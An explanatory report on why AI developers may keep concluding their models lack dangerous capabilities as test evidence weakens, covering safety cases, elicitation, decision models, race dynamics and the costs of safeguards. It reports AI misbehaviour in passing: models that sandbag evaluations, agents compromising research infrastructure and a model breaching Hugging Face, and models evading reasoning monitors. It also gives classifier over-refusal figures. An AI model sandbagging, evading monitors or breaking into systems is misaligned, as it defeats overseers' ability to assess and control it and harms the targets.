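# Why AI developers may keep declaring their models incapable of serious harm as the evidence weakens

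## How a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. A capability is dangerous if it could contribute to very large-scale harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by letting the model break into well-defended computer systems without human direction. For several years, developers mostly found that their models lacked these capabilities, and they gave this as the reason a release was safe. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the limits of its models had until then given it confidence in deploying them.

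An *inability conclusion* is a finding that a model lacks a given dangerous capability. An *inability argument* uses that finding to argue that the model cannot cause the harm and so does not need stronger safeguards. A developer that withdraws an inability conclusion loses money, time and sometimes market position, and the developer is usually the one who judges whether the conclusion still holds. Whether this pressure leads developers to keep inability conclusions after the evidence for them has weakened is an open question, and it is hard to approach without knowing how developers reach these conclusions.

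*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains three kinds of safety argument with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, the diamond is safe even with no lock on the door, which is an inability argument. If the robber is an adult in jail, safety depends on the jail, which is a control argument. If the robber is free and able to steal the diamond but firmly law-abiding, safety depends on the robber's character, which is a trustworthiness argument. An inability argument requires the least work from a developer, who doesn't have to build or maintain controls. But it is also a demanding claim, because it has to hold even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to download.

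### What the conclusion makes unnecessary

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking levels of capability to required safeguards. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A *capability threshold* is the level at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the frameworks of that time contained an implicit inability argument, because they assumed that a system below the thresholds poses no unacceptable risk.

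OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them, all without human help. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must tighten its security, install protections against misuse before releasing the model outside the company, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale internally. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

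A model below High is exempt from all of these requirements. If it stays under the pre-set scores on OpenAI's automated tests, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend no further action. A model that scores above those levels may still be found to lack High capability. The group can order deeper study, and the framework leaves the verdict to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's leadership can then approve or reject the group's recommendation.

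The developer publishes the outcome in a *system card* (some developers say model card), which reports the model's capability and safety tests. The framework itself does not describe the tests in detail, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes.

A developer *concedes* a threshold when it states that a model has crossed it, or that it cannot rule this out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed the Astra model at Critical in cybersecurity, the first model the company had designated at that level, and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

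### The argument step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument in full for cyberattacks. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Their template covers one part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades.

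The developer first specifies who might use the model to cause harm, by what means, and against what target. In the template's running example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer looks for the easiest harms of this kind, since a model that cannot support the simplest attack very probably cannot support a harder one. The developer's list of harms can still be incomplete, because governments keep some attack methods secret and nobody can list kinds of attack that do not exist yet. For these, Goemans and colleagues propose monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the model offline, but they add that developers face strong incentives against withdrawing a model.

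The developer works out which capability a model would need to cause the harm. "Helping a non-expert" is too vague to test, so the template sorts attackers by skill level. The developer then claims that the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above.

Evaluators can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so they choose tasks that stand in for such an attack. In the template, these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver uses hacking skills to find a string of text hidden in a target system. The exercises serve as *rule-out tests*, which evaluators choose because they take a model's failure to mean that it lacks the dangerous capability.

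Inferring that a model lacks a dangerous capability from its poor results on stand-in tasks is often unreliable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such results do not always predict real-world outcomes. It suggests that researchers first check how well a stand-in task predicts results on similar tasks, and gives an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of a passing mark. An R² of 0.25 means that the scores account for a quarter of the variation, so a task can pass with most of the variation unexplained. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure to release a model may pick the tasks on which it does badly.

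The developer next sets the score that would count as a warning. This requires human baselines, which are the scores a non-expert and an apprentice would get on the same exercises with only an internet search to help them. Experiments are the best way to measure these baselines, but volunteers do not have the motives or the practical constraints of real attackers. According to the template itself, the whole argument is less credible without reliable data of this sort.

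The evaluators then run the tests, and the results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the work of bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools such as a web browser, repeated attempts, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Too little of it, called *under-elicitation*, makes the results understate what the model can do. The most demanding standard is to keep improving elicitation until further effort yields little. How much is enough depends on the attacker. An amateur will not get much more out of a model than evaluators can with modest effort, but a state may have private collections of software flaws to train it on. A model might also sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

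If the scores stay below the line in every set-up, and reviewers find no material errors in how the evaluators ran the tests, the developer concludes that the model does not give the non-expert the feared help. If the developer reaches the same conclusion for each harm on the list, it claims that the model poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of cyberattack.

The template treats each claim in the argument as either true or false, but the paper that presents it suggests attaching probabilities instead. Suppose the argument has five links (the list of harms, the choice of tasks, the warning score, the elicitation, the execution) and each holds with 95% probability, independently of the rest. The probability that all five hold is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. If a link fails, the model may still be safe, but the developer has not shown that it is.

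### Why confidence should fall as scores rise

A developer can tolerate weak links in its argument if the model is far below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety. If the warning score is 60% and a model scores 10%, the conclusion would stand even if better elicitation tripled the result. For a model that scores 50%, a fairly small improvement would overturn the conclusion, and so would a small mistake in setting the warning score.

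The UK's AI Security Institute drew this conclusion in its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, writing that confidence in the argument should decrease as results approach the thresholds. Its reasons correspond to the steps above. Evaluators become less sure that the tests represent real dangerous abilities, that a system under the threshold is safe, and that the model is not sandbagging. For a strong model, these doubts determine whether the argument holds, even though they made no practical difference for a weak one.

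A test reaches *saturation* when a model scores so high that the test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this can happen. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. Such a score removes one reason for thinking that a model could not help to build a weapon, though it does not prove that the model could.

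This leaves cases in which the developer can show neither that the model has the capability nor that it lacks it, and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Under a threshold policy, stronger safeguards become mandatory when the developer determines that the model has crossed the threshold. In these cases the developer can take the cautious option, a *precautionary designation*, and treat the model as over the threshold without definite proof, or it can keep its conclusion that the model lacks the capability.

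Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer in early 2025 that inability arguments would fail over the next year. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a sample safety case for a coding agent in which some of the evidence for inability is expert judgement marked "low confidence", with a note that any future version would probably drop the inability part. OpenAI has moved a good way towards other arguments. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes, monitoring and evidence of aligned behaviour as layers of protection, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still presents full safety cases built on such layers as an aspiration.

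The newer arguments still include claims of inability. A developer who relies on monitoring, for example, has to show that the model cannot evade the monitor.

### Why a failed test does not set a ceiling

When a model fails a task, evaluators learn only that it failed under the conditions they tried, whereas a success shows that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on ability but never upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether better elicitation was possible. In one case they cite, a model exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, then 71% after another team gave it better tools. OpenAI's framework likewise treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

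It does not follow that a failed test is worthless. Clymer and colleagues hold that testing can support a strong safety argument when the margin is large, and both positions make sense once one asks how often evaluators would miss a capability that is there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of possessing the capability before anyone tests it, that evaluators miss the capability in one capable model out of ten, and that a model without it always fails. After a failure the chance that the model has it is

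0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and the model then fails a test for it. If weak elicitation makes evaluators miss the capability six times out of ten when it is present, and a model without it always fails, the failure lowers that chance to 13%. If the developer starts from 50%, as it might for a model whose predecessor came close to the capability threshold, the chance falls to 37.5%. Nobody knows the true miss rate, so the developer has to assume one, and that assumption largely determines how reassuring the failure is.

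### Four reasons why a conclusion may outlast its evidence

A developer may keep an inability conclusion that later looks wrong, or that its own data no longer support well, for several reasons. One is honest uncertainty, where the evidence was mixed and a reasonable person could have gone either way. Another is error, such as a fault in the scoring software. A third is immature methods, where the evaluators used the available tools properly but the tools were not good enough. The last is *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by a laxer standard when it supports a conclusion one wants. It does not require bad faith, and people often do it without realizing.

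A single case is unlikely to distinguish between these explanations, but a series of cases might, because the explanations predict different things about which direction mistakes go, whether standards stay stable, and what independent testers find.

| Explanation | Which way mistakes lean | Whether standards shift after results arrive | What independent testers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest uncertainty | Both ways | No; the developer reports the doubt | A spread of answers on either side |
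| Error | Both ways | No; the developer corrects the mistake | A different answer, until someone finds the fault |
| Immature methods | Often towards inability, because weak tests understate ability | Yes, as methods improve, whatever the result was | The same answer, if they use the same methods |
| Motivated reasoning | Towards inability | Yes, mainly after unwelcome results | A different answer, mostly towards greater ability |

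The direction of mistakes is the easiest of these to observe, but also the easiest to misread. Under-elicitation lowers scores and hardly ever raises them, so developers with poor tools would tend to underestimate their models even if they were unbiased. A fair number of expensive mistakes in the other direction, where a developer conceded that a model had reached a threshold and the model later proved weaker than feared, would count against motivated reasoning. Precautionary designations are the natural place to look for such mistakes, although a developer that has already installed the safeguards has little reason to go back and check.

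Shifts in standards are more telling, because better methods should change the standard for welcome and unwelcome results alike. If a developer relies on a test while models fail it and calls the test uninformative only after a model passes, immature methods explain why the test was weak but not why the developer noticed only then. Identifying such a shift requires a standard written down beforehand, which a framework that leaves room for holistic judgement does not fully provide. Saturation also makes the shift harder to interpret, because a rule-out test does lose its value when models pass it, and the developer may be right to discard it. But the developer then needs other evidence to keep a conclusion that rested on the test.

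Independent testers offer the best check on the developer's interest in the result, provided they have no stake of their own. But they often have less time and less access to the model than the developer, so they are more likely to fail to draw out the model's full abilities. Their agreement that a model lacks a capability is therefore weak evidence that it does. If they find more ability than the developer did despite these limits, that result is much harder to explain away.

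Motivated reasoning can also work through the other three causes. If a team rechecks every surprisingly high score but accepts every reassuringly low one, it will correct the errors that overstate the model's capability and keep those that understate it, even though each remaining error is an honest mistake.

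## The theory of why the conclusion may outlast the evidence

A developer could keep an inability conclusion on weak evidence without anyone there being dishonest or confused, and a simple decision model shows how. Let p be the probability, in the developer's own judgement, that its AI model has crossed a capability threshold. Let C be the cost of conceding the threshold, in safeguards, delay and lost sales. Let H be the average harm to expect if the model has crossed the threshold and the developer releases it without stronger safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, conceding saves p × H on average and costs C. Conceding pays when

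p × H > C, which is the same as p > C / H.

The answer depends on whether H covers only the harm to the developer or the harm to society as a whole. Suppose, using invented figures, that C is $200 million and the total harm would be $20 billion, of which the developer would bear $1 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer then does best for itself by conceding once p passes 20%, but it would be best for society if it conceded once p passed 1%.

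Now suppose p is 10%. The developer's expected loss from keeping its conclusion is $100 million, which is less than the $200 million that conceding would cost. The expected loss to society is $2 billion. The developer can keep its conclusion without anyone lying, because the staff may sincerely believe that the model probably lacks the capability, and they estimate a 90% chance that they are right. But developers normally publish the conclusion without a probability, so a system card may read the same whether the developer's estimate is 2% or 19%.

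A rival's imminent release makes things worse, because each week of delay now loses the developer more customers. If that doubles C to $400 million, the developer's point moves from 20% to 40%. Suppose a developer's estimate is still 37.5% after its model has failed a weak test. Self-interest alone would be reason enough to concede before the rival's announcement but not after it, even though the developer has learned nothing new about its model. Society's point barely moves, since most of what the developer loses to a rival is the rival's gain.

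H is an average over everything that might happen after a release, so it can be far smaller than the catastrophe people fear. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose releasing an over-threshold model without safeguards carries a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. H is then $2 billion for society, and $100 million for a developer that bears a twentieth of it. If C is $200 million, conceding costs the developer more than it saves even when p is 100%, so no test result could give it a financial reason to concede. Society would still benefit from a concession whenever p is above 10%.

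C also varies, and it should fall after the first concession. OpenAI's framework says developers can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, and commits the company to start building them when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. If the decision model is roughly right, the pressure should be strongest for the first AI model to reach a given threshold and much weaker for later ones.

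### Motivated reasoning

So far p has been an honest estimate. Motivated reasoning distorts the estimate itself.

The social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people's wishes affect their conclusions through the evidence they look for and the way they judge it. But she also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable to them. A developer could hardly persuade itself that a model can't break into a well-defended network if the model has just done so unaided. It could persuade itself much more easily if the evidence were a middling score on a stand-in task.

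In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) had students test their saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Students who got the bad result took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to recheck it. An evaluation team that rechecks only its high scores does much the same.

Such behaviour also has an innocent explanation. A healthy student has good reason to doubt a test that reports illness. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argued that much of the research on politically motivated reasoning faces this problem, because people usually already believe what they want to be true, and experiments often fail to separate that desire from prior belief. Similarly, a team that has seen many models in a row fail a test for a dangerous capability has good reason to suspect a bug when one passes.

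An experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) avoids this problem by assigning interests at random. Participants read the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident and predicted what the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the plaintiff predicted higher awards than those playing the defendant. The gap was much smaller among participants who learned their role only after reading the file, which suggests that most of the bias arises while people take in the evidence. AI developers are like the participants who knew their role beforehand, because they know which result they want before testing starts.

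People also avoid facts that would make a preferred choice harder to justify. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which is mainly about whether AI models look up safety information, reviews research on this. In the best-known experiment, by Dana and colleagues in 2007, participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Most chose the equal split when they could see both amounts. When they had to press a button to see the stranger's amount, many didn't press it, though it was free, and took the $6. The equivalent for a developer would be deciding it has no time for another round of elicitation.

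These were individuals playing for small sums. Evaluators at an AI company work in teams, publish some of their results and know that outsiders may repeat the tests, all of which could reduce the bias. But they also work on ambiguous evidence with much more money at stake.

### How a lax rule for combining tests can rescue a conclusion

The rule a developer uses to combine test results matters as much as the tests themselves. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five independent tests has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the developer keeps concluding that the model is incapable of serious harm whenever at least one test clears it, the developer has an 83% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five tests must clear the model, that chance falls to 0.24% (0.3⁵).

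Nobody would openly adopt the first rule, but a team can drift into it. When a test suggests that the model could cause serious harm, the team looks for a flaw in the test. Every test has flaws, so the team finds one, sets the result aside, and does the same with the next test. If it stops when a test suggests that the model is safe, it has applied the first rule, even though each decision was defensible. OpenAI's framework leaves room for holistic judgement and does not rule this out.

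The strict rule, which requires all five tests to clear a model, also flags some safe models. If each test independently has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the rule flags 41% of them. A developer can therefore object to the rule in good faith.

All this assumes that the tests fail independently, which they probably don't. The same team often runs them with the same tools, so weak elicitation would lower all five scores, and a model that underperforms on purpose could do so on every test. If the tests always failed together, five would provide no more evidence than one, and the developer would be wrong 30% of the time under any rule. The table also shows a case in between, where the five tests share one outcome half the time and are independent otherwise.

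| The developer keeps its conclusion if | Clears a dangerous model, independent tests | Clears a dangerous model, partly correlated tests | Flags a safe model, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one test clears the model | 83% | 57% | 0.001% |
| at least three tests clear it | 16% | 23% | 0.9% |
| all five tests clear it | 0.24% | 15% | 41% |

Correlation makes the lax rule somewhat less bad but the strict rule about sixty times worse. If one mistake could have produced all five of a developer's clean results, they provide much less reassurance than five independent results would.

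### Formal models of capability testing

Even honest tests tend to understate what a model can do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) analyzes how late such tests detect that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The paper places AI models on a single scale of danger and assumes that evaluators take the highest level any test detects as their estimate. It also assumes that a test never detects a level beyond the model's true ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

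In the simplest case the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a sensitivity of r. When a model has moved a distance d past a threshold, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is

1 − e^(−rd).

The chance of detection is zero at the moment of crossing, when d is zero, and reaches one half only when d is about 0.69/r. Doubling the sensitivity halves that lag but doesn't remove it. Even an honest developer will therefore tend to concede late if it waits for its tests to detect a crossing.

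Bova and colleagues name competition between developers and uncertainty about how fast capabilities grow as the two causes of such failures. Competition can stop developers from building sensitive tests, or stop anyone from acting on the results. The lack of sensitive tests is harder to see from outside, because a developer that spends too little on testing keeps r low without misreading any result.

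Other work studies cases in which the company that supplies the data profits from a favourable verdict. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a regulator that decides how strong a company's statistical evidence must be, knowing that the company wants approval, and check the model against public data on drug approvals. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that ordinary pass/fail tests often give AI providers who break the rules a reason to apply anyway. If a test wrongly passes 5% of non-compliant models, a provider with such a model profits on average from applying whenever the market is worth more than twenty times the application fee.

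Both papers describe a stricter arrangement than the one behind most conclusions that a model is incapable of serious harm. In the papers, a regulator sets the standard, whereas under a voluntary safety framework the developer sets it, runs most of the tests and earns the revenue.

### Races between developers

The rival in the first example only doubled C, but in race models the rivals also make choices. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which recounts both results, divides the push to race into impatience for profit, the risk that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. In this report's terms, the second is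 the gap between the developer's H and society's, and the third is what a rival adds to C.

Competing developers do not always race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, in which the leader holds back until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

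If the yearly risk of disaster is constant, both firms gain from pacing together when that risk exceeds (1 − g) × k. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and k is the rate at which their profits grow if both race. For example, if racing would increase profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the break-even risk is 5% a year.

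Both firms in this model know the risk, whereas real developers estimate it, partly from their own capability tests. If an inability conclusion leads them to estimate the risk at 2% when it is really 8%, they will race where accurate estimates would have led them both to prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built for a while, because a firm that stops pacing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Since rivals can learn something about a developer's private progress from a concession, withholding it could also make pacing harder to sustain.

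*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can each stop permanently. If each learns only slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. This cannot happen if each sees immediately when the other stops. But not every increase in openness helps, because faster news also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

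*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of a laboratory game by Domingos and Han in which two players run a simplified race, choosing safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a player forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns a player more in every round whatever the other player does, and its only drawback is a private risk that builds up over the game. The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is that players who fall behind become more likely to choose unsafe development. If this carries over to companies, the developer in second place deserves the most scrutiny. It may not, because the players have no test results to interpret and no conclusions to announce.

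### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

OpenAI's own rules allow for pressure from rivals. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

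The clause applies only to safeguards, so a model rated High stays at High, but the rating may cost the developer less. In the first example, the rival's release raised C to $400 million and the developer's point to 40%. If lighter safeguards bring C back down to $250 million and still prevent nearly all the harm, the point falls to 25%, and the developer has less reason to keep its inability conclusion. If they prevent only half the harm, conceding saves the developer $500 million instead of $1 billion, and the point rises to 50%.

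*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, and calls the clause good on balance. But it doubts that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The argument for the clause is sound. If attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than they otherwise would. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group weighs this baseline risk whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI also decides whether the clause's conditions hold, and a developer looking for an excuse would make the same argument. If several developers each aim to be only a little safer than the least careful one, standards can fall across the industry even if they all keep their promises.

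### How much of the harm developers bear

In the first example, the developer concedes too late from society's point of view because it bears only a twentieth of the harm. If it bore half, the probability at which it concedes would fall from 20% to 2%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. It adds that these effects have to be established for each setting.

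Liability raises the developer's share of the losses, but only to a point. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, and damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars would exceed the value of many companies. Victims would also have to trace the harm to a particular model.

Reputation and staff pressure can restrain a developer even if no disaster occurs. Suppose that when a developer wrongly clears a model, outsiders or employees have an even chance of finding out, and that exposure would cost the developer $600 million. That adds $300 million to the expected cost of being wrong, and the probability of danger at which the developer would stop clearing the model falls from 20% to about 15%. Under OpenAI's framework, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations, which probably raises the odds of discovery.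 However, staff who own shares also have a reason to want the release. Conceding that a model has reached a threshold can help a developer as well as hurt it.

In August 2026, OpenAI decided, on what it called preliminary evidence, that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it applied stricter controls before it had a definite answer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the tighter security. This conduct fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, because a developer that cared only about its own losses might have waited.

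But OpenAI made that decision weeks after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios described increased scrutiny of the leading developers, and being wrong about the next model had just become more damaging. OpenAI may care more about harm to others than the decision model assumes, or its own H may have gone up. Almost any decision fits the inequality if p, C and H are chosen afterwards, so testing the theory requires independent figures, and C is the easiest to observe.

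## What conceding a threshold has cost developers

In the decision model, C stands for the cost of conceding, and three releases show roughly what it includes. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code by itself, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and began releasing the model four weeks later. Neither company put a figure on lost sales when explaining these decisions, so the costs that outsiders can see are engineering work, computing power, refused requests and time.

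### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards.

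Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs the model weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying out such large files would take a thief a long time. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of its staff, just inside the 5–10% that the ASL-3 standard anticipated. Only part of that share is due to the concession, since a company with valuable secrets would employ many of these people anyway.

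Anthropic installed classifiers to prevent misuse. These AI models read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards, and hired firms to search black markets for them.

Anthropic described the classifiers' extra computing only as "moderate". For an earlier research version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 23.7% more computing for inference, the work of running a model to answer requests, and a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Both later fell. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that would have refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, some of them no doubt rightly. A first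 check that needs little computing passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a second check that needs more. The paper reports a computing overhead of 3.5%, but measured against the previous generation of classifiers, so the number can't be compared directly with the 23.7%.

Anthropic exempts vetted customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to build the safeguards, though it did not yet know whether its next model, Opus 4, would need them. This allowed it to launch Opus 4 and the safeguards together, and its report mentions no delay.

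### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had no definite evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI explained in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High. Recent improvements each looked minor, but OpenAI believed that together they could push a model past that threshold.

The safeguards built on more than a year of work. A fast classifier screens all of the product's traffic for anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether that material is dangerous. OpenAI tuned both to catch as much dangerous material as possible and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. On a set of hard examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Those examples were borderline cases and past jailbreaks,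 so the error rate for ordinary users could be quite different. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety reported needless caution by the product in 25 of their 179 submissions.

OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme to let vetted customers in fields such as biodefence use a less restricted version. The system card gives no figure for computing cost or delay.

OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating and applied the associated safeguards. By then the company had already designed the checks, recruited the outside testers and set up the review process. The decision model predicts this pattern, in which the first concession takes the most resources, but without figures for either release, nobody can say how much less the second one took.

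### Astra and the Hugging Face incident

Of the three cases, Astra placed the greatest burden on its developer. It is also the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI was already tightening its controls after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. According to OpenAI's 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra had played no part in the break-in, and the company had reached its conclusion about the model only the night before publication.

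OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the clearest account of which came first. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause appears to have followed the shutdown, which would mean it ended before the Astra finding. At the Black Hat security conference that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff was already describing a deliberate slowdown in research to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

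| Cost | Began after the Hugging Face incident | Added because of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Research systems | Shutdown on 20 July, then stronger isolation from the internet and other networks | The strictest security level for all work on Astra and cyber models |
| Training | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | A pause for any Astra work that did not yet meet the new standard |
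| Monitoring | Wider coverage of training and tests | Coverage of every use of Astra with tools |
| Release | None for Astra that OpenAI has specified | Delay, extra testing and limited access to cyber features |

Some costs can't be assigned neatly to either event. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. It first wanted higher standards of safety and security for the training environment, and both events gave it reasons to want them. The "great cost and delays" that OpenAI reported in August also covered the whole effort. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The cost of investigating the hack does clearly belong to the incident, and experts estimated it at $4 million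 to $15 million in computing.

The monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. It checks the model's internal activity at every step, passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, and alerts staff, who must pause the work unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors and did not plan to charge customers for the overhead. The overhead would be 10% of OpenAI's original inference bill if it monitored half of its inference, and 2% if it monitored a tenth. OpenAI also required monitoring in training and tests for less capable models, so only the overhead from monitoring Astra's everyday use with tools follows from the concession.

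This money may also buy less protection over time. OpenAI reported in the Astra system card that when testers told models of this class to try, the models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning.

The best figures on lost research concern the week after 7 August. The processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% and made up about 85% of the loss. These percentages show how large the two groups were. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to the rest, then

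0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A.

Astra-class work was therefore about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the compute "moved rather than stopped".

The real loss could be larger than 2%, because researchers had to give up the experiments they most wanted to run. But the 59.2% does not measure lost progress on capabilities either, because most Astra-class runs in the preceding weeks had tested safety and security improvements.

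OpenAI also acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's development and release. It hasn't said when it would otherwise have released the model. Since Astra was still in testing on 7 August and its release began on 3 September, the concession can't have delayed the first release by more than 27 days. Customers waited longer to use Astra for the most advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI opened first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

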